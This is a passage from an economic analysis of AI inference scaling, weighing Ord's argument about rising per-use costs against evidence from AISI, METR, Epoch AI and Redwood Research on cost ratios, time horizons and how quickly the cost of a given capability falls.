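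All these gains depend on a person or program recognising the correct answer. When Brown and colleagues gave a small model mathematics problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. But when the system had to choose one answer by majority vote or with a separate scoring model, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, although the user would have paid a hundred times as much.

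A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also lets through a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. With unlimited attempts, the chance that this answer is correct approaches

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If the checker's error rate f is 1%, the limit is about 50% for a problem the model solves on 1% of attempts, and only 9% for one it solves on 0.1%. More attempts can't raise either limit, so the checker's error rate determines how hard a problem can be before extra spending stops helping.

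Extra spending can increase error when the checker is bad. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a simple statistical model in which a judge scores k candidate answers and the system favours those with high scores. If the judge's standard differs too much from the truth, error falls at first and then rises as k grows, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the judge scores highly. They observed a similar optimal number of candidates when small language models solved school mathematics problems and another model judged the answers. With a perfect judge, the squared error in their theory falls as 1/k², much faster than a logarithmic improvement, although the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

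Mathematical proofs and software come closest to having perfect checkers, since a computer can verify a proof or run a program's tests. But even in software, Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

The AISI curves probably overstate the returns from ordinary use, because they count a problem as solved if any of the model's submissions was correct, even when the model didn't know which one. Telling models whether each submission was right also made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and nine without it. A business that asks for strategic advice seldom has such feedback, so it should expect lower returns than a programmer with a good set of tests.

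### Cheaper, steeper and higher curves

A better model can improve the curve in three ways. It can shift the curve left, so that every score costs less by the same factor. It can make the curve steeper, so that each further gain needs a smaller multiple of spending. It can also raise the curve's ceiling, so that the model can reach scores that were previously impossible at any cost.

In the earlier example, the model scores 20% for one cent and 80% for a dollar. Moving the curve left by a factor of ten lowers the cost of 80% to ten cents, but the next ten points still multiply the cost by 2.15. Doubling the slope b to 60 also lowers the cost of 80% to ten cents, and the next ten points multiply it by only 1.47. Cheaper chips move the curve left when the horizontal axis is in dollars, but they can't change its slope.

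Ord regards a steeper slope or a higher ceiling as the real sign of progress. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program ignore moves that can't affect its decision. It halves the exponent in the computation needed to look ahead, which doubles the slope. To detect such a change, researchers must test models at overlapping budgets, because a higher score may only reflect more computation. OpenAI's o3 scored far above o1 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but its most expensive version used over 1,000 times the computation of the cheapest o1.

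In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family. Larger models needed fewer attempts to reach a given level of performance, but models of all sizes had to multiply their attempts by about the same factor for each further gain.

Theory gives reason to expect more than this from better training. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analysed a simple model in which each problem has its own intrinsic difficulty. As training improves, fewer problems remain nearly impossible, so the repeated-sampling curve gets steeper. The slope stops increasing once only the intrinsic difficulty is left. Levi concludes that a developer should invest in training until the slope approaches this limit and then spend on more attempts. Ord's exchange rate assumes a fixed return to inference, so it omits this benefit of training.

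The AISI results suggest that slopes have increased on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a model's release date and the slope of its curve. The correlation would be 1 if newer models always had steeper curves. It was 0.94 for hacking challenges and 0.6 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath. With six models, 0.6 means that the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of 15 pairs. The correlation was only 0.2 for SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

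Part of the increase may reflect where each model was on its S-curve. An older model that solves almost nothing is still on the flat lower part, while a newer one has reached the steep middle. The benefit to a user with a given budget is the same either way, but it may not continue once the newer models approach the top of the curve.

Ceilings rose more consistently, with newer models doing better at the largest budget on nearly every test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that older models also gained from larger budgets, but by less than newer ones. Success on hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of tokens, up to 50 million per attempt. Logarithmic returns like these are easier to afford when the smallest budgets cost a few cents. An average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost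 less than $60.

Models have also improved at a fixed budget on a longer hacking test, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

### Test scores, task length and value

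The main objection to premise 2 is that points on a test are a poor measure of what a user gets for the money. A small gain in accuracy may turn an unusable system into a usable one. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. At 90% accuracy per step, the system completes 12% of jobs, and at 99% it completes 82%.

On the S-curve described above, with a ceiling of 100%, gaining those nine points raises the cost by a factor of 54. If a step originally cost one cent, the cost of a job rises from 20 cents to about $10.90. The user pays about $15 for each failure avoided, which is a bargain despite the very poor returns in accuracy if a person would otherwise spend an hour redoing the job.

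The choice of scale matters even more for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the time horizon of models on hacking tasks. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. This sevenfold increase for 20 times the tokens corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.65. Each doubling of the token budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.6, whereas logarithmic returns would have added a fixed number of hours.

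Returns can be logarithmic in test score but proportional in value to the user. Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take a person one minute, ten minutes, 100 minutes and 1,000 minutes, and that the tokens a model needs are proportional to the task's length. Each tenfold increase in tokens then adds 25 percentage points to the score, so the returns look logarithmic. But the newly solved tasks are ten times as long as the previous ones, and each may be worth ten times as much to the user.

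This supports Redwood Research's doubts about applying premise 2 to longer tasks. Returns are roughly logarithmic when a user wants the same question answered more reliably, but the cost of a longer job grows with its length, though in AISI's data the token allowance per hour of human work also rose almost threefold. The evidence mainly covers hacking and programming, where models can check their own work. Also, a task that takes a person longer isn't always worth more.

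## Whether recent progress was bought with higher cost per use

Premise 3 of Ord's argument is that recent gains depend largely on inference and that future gains will too. If so, each advance makes models more expensive to use, and what users will pay limits progress. The first reasoning models fit this description well, since most of their advantage over earlier models came from writing much longer answers. Later models fit it less well. The cost per task has risen steeply, but apparently because models now do longer tasks. On the software tasks with the best data, a successful attempt costs about 3% of what a person would cost.

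### Longer answers in the first reasoning models

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score in two ways. It can improve answers of a given length without raising the cost of each use. It can also teach the model to make good use of longer answers, which cost more every time. In October 2025, Ord separated the two effects for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, using test results collected by Epoch AI.

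Ord compared Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he presumed was Anthropic's starting point. He plotted test scores against output tokens, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths lay close to a straight line, and the older model's score lay slightly below it. The vertical gap between the older model's score and the line is the gain from training at the same answer length. The rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

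| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on the MATH problems and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond. The 92% is probably too high, because scores near 0% or 100% can't follow a straight line. Using an S-curve, Ord attributed more of the gain on that test to training, but still much less than half. If Anthropic started from a better model than Ord assumed, reinforcement learning accounts for even less of the gain at the same length.

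Almost all of the extra cost came from using the models, not training them. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning may have added only about 1% to the cost of training these early models. In the first section's example, where inference makes up half of the 2-cent average cost, using 30 times the tokens on every query would raise the average to about 31 cents. Training would account for 0.01 cents of the increase.

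Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed only about half of the improvement to longer reasoning. According to Ord, they credited training with the whole difference between the older model and Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. But even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7's answers were about twice as long as the older model's, which Ho and Berg acknowledged as a source of uncertainty. At the slope Ord measured on the MATH problems, doubling the length adds almost six points. Counting those points as a gain from training raises training's share of the improvement from 18% to about a third. On GPQA Diamond, the same correction raises it from 37% to slightly over half. The two estimates therefore differ less over the data than over whether to attribute the gain from doubled length to training or to longer reasoning.

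Any such division is partly a convention, because the two causes work together. Without the reinforcement learning, the older model probably couldn't have made good use of 30 times the tokens, so most of the 28 points required both. Ord's division is still more useful for the economic argument, because a customer has to pay for the tokens to get those 28 points, regardless of what made the tokens useful.

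The decomposition covers one model from one company, when reasoning was new. Ord considered comparisons between successive generations of reasoning models more important, but outsiders can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning in those comparisons, because each release also improves in other ways. AISI's measurements are partial evidence on this question. In a passage quoted by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models gained mainly by completing harder tasks and completing them more reliably, rather than by needing fewer tokens for the same result. This supports Ord to the extent that the new abilities appear only at large budgets. But the researchers gave old and new models the same budgets, so extra tokens can't explain the newer models' lead. Newer models also completed more steps of AISI's simulated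 network attack on an unchanged token budget.

### Returns to further reinforcement learning

Since training is a one-time cost, a company would like to keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning without making their answers longer. Ord argued that this works, but only slowly.

His main evidence is a second panel of OpenAI's o1 chart, which plots the AIME score against the amount of reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, fits this estimate. It shows the score on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

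If the slope is half as steep, ten times the reinforcement learning should help about as much as three times the tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and its charts show that o1 needs about three times the tokens to match o3. Ord found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5. That comparison is weaker evidence, because he had to infer how much reinforcement learning went into GPT-5, and other improvements could have produced the same gap.

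Cutting token use to a third is very valuable to a company with many customers, and at first it cost almost nothing. In the table, pre-training costs 1, and each row uses ten times as much reinforcement learning as the row before. The last column shows the lifetime inference bill, as a multiple of the previous row's training cost, at which the saving in tokens covers the extra training.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase over previous row | Inference bill needed to repay it |
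|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 0.13 times training |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 1.2 times training |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 6.6 times training |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 12 times training |

A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains from this source. The table supports this view if companies spend similar amounts on training and inference, since the fourth row requires spending more than six times as much on inference as on training.

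Reinforcement learning is even less efficient when compared with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord estimates that matching one such step takes 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. He attributes the reinforcement learning figure to how little a model learns from each attempt, which gives it less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as predicting text does.

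Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data can't support a figure as precise as 10,000. Ord had to read the slopes off a few points on unnumbered axes. The slope also depends on the training method. In one published comparison, a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common older one, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Since then, companies have probably made it much more efficient, partly by training on better and more varied tasks.

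Doubling the slope would make a large difference to capability. The 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold one, and ten times the reinforcement learning would be worth ten times the tokens instead of three. Doubling the slope would help less if a company only wanted to lower the cost of existing abilities. In the fourth row, the inference bill needed to repay the training would fall from 6.6 to 5 times the training cost, because cutting 90% of the tokens saves only about a third more than cutting 68%.

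Epoch AI accepts much of the rest of Ord's case. It agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, using more inference is often more efficient than more training. But reinforcement learning also lets models do things they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Many of these new tasks inherently need more steps, so they are expensive even if the model works efficiently.

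### Longer tasks and more expensive work

A rising bill can therefore mean two different things, as Redwood Research pointed out in its reply to Ord. The model may be doing more work, or it may be charging more for the same work. To tell them apart, divide the cost of the model's work on a task by what a person would cost for the same task. With this cost ratio,

AI bill = cost ratio × human cost of the task

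If tasks get eight times as long and the cost ratio stays constant, the AI costs eight times as much per task but is still as cheap relative to a human worker as before. If the cost ratio rises, the AI's cost advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the ratio reaches 1.

The table compares two ways cost might grow with task length, for a person who costs $120 an hour and a model that starts at 3% of that. In the first, cost is proportional to length. In the second, each doubling of length takes eight times the computation, which Redwood Research gives as an example of returns that are much worse than proportional but still useful.

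| Task length | Human cost | AI cost if proportional | Cost ratio | AI cost at eight times per doubling | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | 3% | $3.60 | 3% |
| 2 hours | $240 | $7.20 | 3% | $29 | 12% |
| 4 hours | $480 | $14.40 | 3% | $230 | 48% |
| 8 hours | $960 | $28.80 | 3% | $1,843 | 192% |

The cost rises in both cases, but only the second approaches an economic limit, at a little under six hours. The AISI hacking tests from the previous section fall between the two, because doubling the time horizon there took about 2.9 times the token allowance.

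Redwood Research expects every model to show both patterns. On short tasks, a model's cost grows in proportion to length, as a person's does, but beyond some length the returns get much worse. A better model stays in the proportional range for longer. If most progress consists of extending that range, developers can repeat it without making AI less competitive with human labour. Redwood Research suspected that this described most progress in 2025. The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were a likely exception, because the methods behind them probably used far more computation relative to the human effort. But Redwood Research illustrated the idea with invented data, so the claim needed a test.

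### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

METR has the most suitable data, because it records how long its tasks take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

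In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord asked whether the growth of these horizons was becoming unaffordable. He compared this possibility to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. METR told him that he couldn't answer the question from its total spending on each model. It gives models enough tokens to reach their best performance, and often well more than that, so the total may be many times what the result required.

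Ord turned instead to a chart METR had released with its results for GPT-5, which shows how each model's time horizon rises with the amount it may spend per task. He defined three quantities:

- The hourly cost is the cost of a task at the model's time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon in human working hours.
- The sweet spot is the point on the curve where the hourly cost is lowest. Up to there, the horizon grows faster than spending.
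- The saturation point is where returns have fallen so far that 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%.

At their most cost-effective, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, compared with at least $120 an hour for a human software engineer. But the models became far more expensive near the limit of their abilities.

| Model | Cost per hour on shorter tasks | Cost per hour near its limit |
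|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

For GPT-5, these rates imply a budget of about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task. The budget grows about 25-fold for a task 2.7 times as long, which is slightly worse than needing eight times the computation each time task length doubles. Taken at face value, these figures put GPT-5 in the range where costs soon exceed a person's as tasks get longer.

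The model also fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, and retrying doesn't always help. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who pays for repeated attempts at a task the model always fails gets nothing.

Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of AI agents would lag further and further behind METR's trend. He acknowledged that the sample was small and that he hadn't plotted cost against release date or calculated a trend line. He also suspected that OpenAI's newer models might be several times cheaper than the chart implied, because METR had estimated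 their costs from the price of o1. If o3 cost a third as much as the chart implied, its hourly cost would fall from $350 to just below the human rate.

METR researcher David Rein had a different impression of the costs. In episode 47 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026), recorded in September 2025, he said that METR had been allowing about 8 million tokens per task. He thought this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person on the longer tasks, though he didn't have exact figures. He too expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using more computation.

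### The cost ratio in METR's data

A reader of Redwood Research's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. A 2026 analysis on Redwood Research's blog applied a version of this test to METR's public data and reached the opposite conclusion from Ord.

The analysis estimates the cost of each attempt from its token count and the model's listed price. For each model, it then selects the successfully completed tasks whose length was close to the model's 50% time horizon. The median ratio of model cost to human cost was about 3% for recent frontier models, or $3.60 an hour at Ord's human rate. The ratio did not trend upward as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

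Bills can grow much larger even if the ratio stays constant. If time horizons double every three months, they grow 16-fold in a year, and so does the cost of a task at the horizon.

The most direct test of premise 3 in the analysis caps the AI's cost. It defines an affordable time horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing for less than a given fraction of the human cost. If rising cost ratios had driven progress, progress would have been slower under a fixed limit. But since 2024, the affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit. If human work costs $120 an hour, the 1/32 limit is $3.75 for a task that takes a human an hour. Tighter limits exclude some models, but enough remain that the trend is almost as fast.

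### Why the estimates disagree

The largest difference comes from how the two methods handle budgets. Ord divides the spending limit a model needs to reach a given time horizon by the length of that horizon. But METR calculates the horizon from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so successes on very long tasks also raise it. For those successes to count, the limit has to cover the full cost of the tasks.

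Suppose a model costs $4 for each hour a task would take a human, so an eight-hour task costs $32. If the model's horizon reaches two hours only when the spending limit is high enough for it to finish some eight-hour tasks, Ord's method divides $32 by two and gives $16 an hour, four times the true rate. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5. Above a limit of $10 per task, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks of four to sixteen hours, while its successful attempts at one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29. The blog analysis estimates that Ord's method overstated the typical cost of success by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one.

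The upward trend in Ord's data also depends on the prices METR used. Much of it comes from o3 and GPT-5, the two models METR had priced at o1's rate, which had the highest hourly costs. Ord noted that a later METR chart, which uses token counts instead of dollars, shows the same link between cost and time horizon for more models. It also shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, which suggests that the dollar figures for OpenAI were too high.

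Counting only successful attempts favours the lower estimate. At any given task length, models tend to succeed on the tasks that are easy for them, and these are also cheap. This probably explains why cost ratios in the data fall as tasks get longer. Including failed attempts raises the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were expensive, but changes it little for most other models. The ratio also stays well below 1 at the 80% time horizon, where models complete most tasks and this selection effect is weaker. Counting only successes may therefore make the 3% estimate too low, but it doesn't seem to hide a rising trend.

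When attempts are this cheap, AI can save money even if it often fails. Suppose each task goes to the AI first and to a person only if the AI fails. Let a be the cost of the AI's attempt and v the cost of checking it, both as fractions of the human cost, and let s be the chance of success. The average cost is a + v + (1 − s), compared with 1 for using the person alone, so trying the AI first saves money whenever a + v is less than s. If a is 3% and s is 50%, it saves money as long as checking costs less than 47% of the human cost. In that case, the cost of checking limits the use of AI far more than the cost of inference does.

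The blog analysis is more convincing than Ord's on whether past gains in time horizon required a rising cost ratio. It measures what attempts cost instead of what the limit allowed, covers more recent models, and tests the trend under fixed limits. However, its prices are rough because they come from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, and assume equal numbers of input and output tokens. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, OpenRouter charged twice Anthropic's own price. Errors like this in older models' costs could hide a modest rise in the ratio, but hardly a large one.

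A constant cost ratio also doesn't show that models use a constant amount of computation per hour of human work. They may use more each year while falling computation prices roughly offset the increase. Gundlach and colleagues, whom METR quotes, found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps requiring more spending. If prices stopped falling, growing use of computation would raise the ratio.

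These results also don't show what happens on tasks outside METR's collection. METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and it found that models do worse on messier work. Its collection has also become too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's page gives no costs, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

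The part of premise 3 about the future is also unresolved. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecasts, much as Ord does, that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of compute spending.

### Costs on an open-ended problem

METR's newest cost data come from a July 2026 comparison of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). Contest participants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Unlike the time-horizon tasks, the speedrun has no fixed endpoint, so more spending can always bring further improvement.

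METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the amount it can spend before a person with the same budget would achieve more. METR concluded that people need about 16 hours for a 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six models work alone, each with up to $10,000 for tokens and computer time.

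Repeat measurements confirmed no improvements from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.5 reduced the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, with expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300 respectively. All the models had the same spending limit, so the newer models' better results did not come from a larger budget.

Above those horizons, the agents were more expensive than people. A 1.5% speedup would cost about $3,750 in human labour, so a $10,000 run by Opus 4.8 has a cost ratio of 2.7, and the ratio for GPT-5.5 is 4. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which METR attributes partly to its own setup, because it gave the agents constant access to 32 graphics processors. Inference made up the remaining 10% to 30%, and counting only that, the ratio would still be between 0.3 and 1.2, at least ten times the 3% in the time-horizon data.

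Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon runs out of them. Many of the changes the agents tried were small adjustments to settings. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of its solution, but most recombined the same few settings. METR considers this pattern, in which agents outperform people at low spending but fall behind at high spending, typical of most tasks in 2026.

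The exact horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR's own alternatives show.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, since its figure leaves out much of the reading and discussion behind each idea. A higher human cost would make the agents look better by comparison. But the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from GPT-5.5 was worth adopting.

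The contest gives Ord's concern more support than the time-horizon data do. When a user wants the best possible result on a hard problem, an agent can become more expensive than a person within a few thousand dollars of spending. But the comparison goes out of date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance and wastes less effort on dead ends, which would lower the cost of both experiments and tokens.

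## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

Premise 4 of Ord's argument is that computation gets cheaper, but too slowly to offset the growth in how much computation each query needs. For any one capability, the evidence is against this premise. The cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, compared with the factor of 4 that Ord used in early 2025. In his test case, the cost fell to the human level in about one year instead of five. But the cost of the best available performance has also risen, so the premise holds at the frontier.

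### Three costs that move separately

A claim that AI is getting cheaper or more expensive can refer to any of three quantities:

- The price per token is the figure on a provider's price list.
- The cost of a fixed level of performance is the least a user can pay for a given result, such as 80% on a particular test.
- The cost of the best performance is what it takes to run whichever model has the highest score at the time.

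The second and third also depend on how many tokens a model uses. Anthropic charged the same price per token for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as for Opus 4.5. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), the new model used 30% to 60% more tokens on a set of 220 professional tasks, which made it the most expensive model the company had run on them.

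A model with a higher token price can also cost less to use if it needs fewer tokens. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2, up from $10 for GPT-5.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.2 would still be cheaper on complex tasks because it needed fewer tokens. At these prices, it would have to use at least 29% fewer output tokens to be cheaper.

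A single release can make old results cheaper and the best result more expensive. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in September 2026. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), its low reasoning setting matched the score of Gemini 3.6 Flash, released six weeks earlier, at 30% lower cost per task. Its high setting scored better than Gemini 3.6 Flash but cost about 40% more per task.

With logarithmic returns to inference, setting a new record can become more expensive even as the cost of a given capability falls. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) give the example of inference prices falling tenfold while one more percentage point takes 100 times as much inference. Matching the old record then costs a tenth of what it originally did, while beating it by a point costs ten times the original amount.

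### Why the same result gets cheaper

Better chips are the simplest reason the cost falls. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing performance falls by 30% a year, or a factor of about 1.4.

Providers also get more tokens out of each chip. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, the chip handles many users' requests together, so one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. Speculative decoding produces several tokens for one user from a single reading. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes an example in V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, where a small draft module proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once.

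A third technique is to store the intermediate results for text the model has already read. This helps agents most, because they reread their whole history at every step. Without storage, an agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens to its history at each step processes about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 are new. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, roughly the discount Gundlach and colleagues describe, storage cuts the cost of reading by a factor of 8.5.

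AI models now help find such savings. In July 2026, OpenAI described using its GPT-5.6 Sol model to improve its serving software. The model found calculations that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, according to the company's account (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Improvements in chips and serving explain only part of the decline. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years means the cost drops by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. The cost of a given result falls faster because developers also find ways to get it with smaller models and fewer tokens.

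Smaller models can match older, larger ones partly through distillation, in which a developer trains them to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Many new models also use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each token. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold with such methods takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute, so some of the measured decline in cost comes from developers replacing a recurring cost with a one-time cost.

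Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's example, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on the FrontierMath test in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that on its low reasoning setting. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

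### Measured rates

Gundlach and colleagues made the most careful measurements. They collected the lowest token prices available between April 2024 and November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. They then estimated how fast the cost fell for models with the same score, leaving out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

The table shows the factor by which the cost fell each year. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The last column removes the effect of cheaper chips.

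| Test | All models (90% interval) | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | – | – |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no decline in cost. The mathematics result may partly reflect falling profit margins, since the cost fell much faster across all models than among open-weight models alone. Excluding the effects of competition and chips, the cost still falls by a factor of about three a year. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this is close to the rate at which pre-training has become more efficient.

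The average combines very different rates for different levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of scoring in the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest range, where costs were already low.

Some published estimates are far higher. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. It compared prices per token, so it didn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. It also began in April 2023, when the market was new. Epoch AI now considers that analysis poor evidence on this question and estimates, very roughly, that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

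According to the latest figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which measure capacity instead of price, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, before counting any gains from models that need fewer tokens.

### How long users have to wait

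If costs fall at a constant rate, the wait for an expensive capability is

years until affordable = log(current cost / acceptable cost) / log(annual decline)

| Current cost relative to acceptable cost | Falls 4 times a year | Falls 5 times a year | Falls 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.9 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3 years |

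In the first section's example, an ordinary user waited four years for a capability that cost 100 times too much. At the measured rates, with costs falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the wait is two to three years. The wait depends on the logarithm of the acceptable cost, so a user willing to pay twice as much gets the capability only three to five months earlier.

### The test case: o3 on ARC-AGI

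Ord applied this reasoning to OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. The month before, a preview version of the model had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. To do this, for each puzzle o3 produced 1,024 samples, using about 57 million tokens.

In the Forethought essay on the o1 chart, Ord put o3's cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. He expected algorithms to improve threefold a year and computation to get 1.4 times cheaper, which together would cut the cost by a factor of about 4 each year and close the thousandfold gap in five years. Allowing for uncertainty, he guessed that AI would beat o3's score at human-level cost in less than six years.

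It took about a year. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88 per puzzle by February 2026. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). The o3 figures in the table are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which now gives a higher cost for o3 than Ord did and puts the human cost at about $5.

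| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
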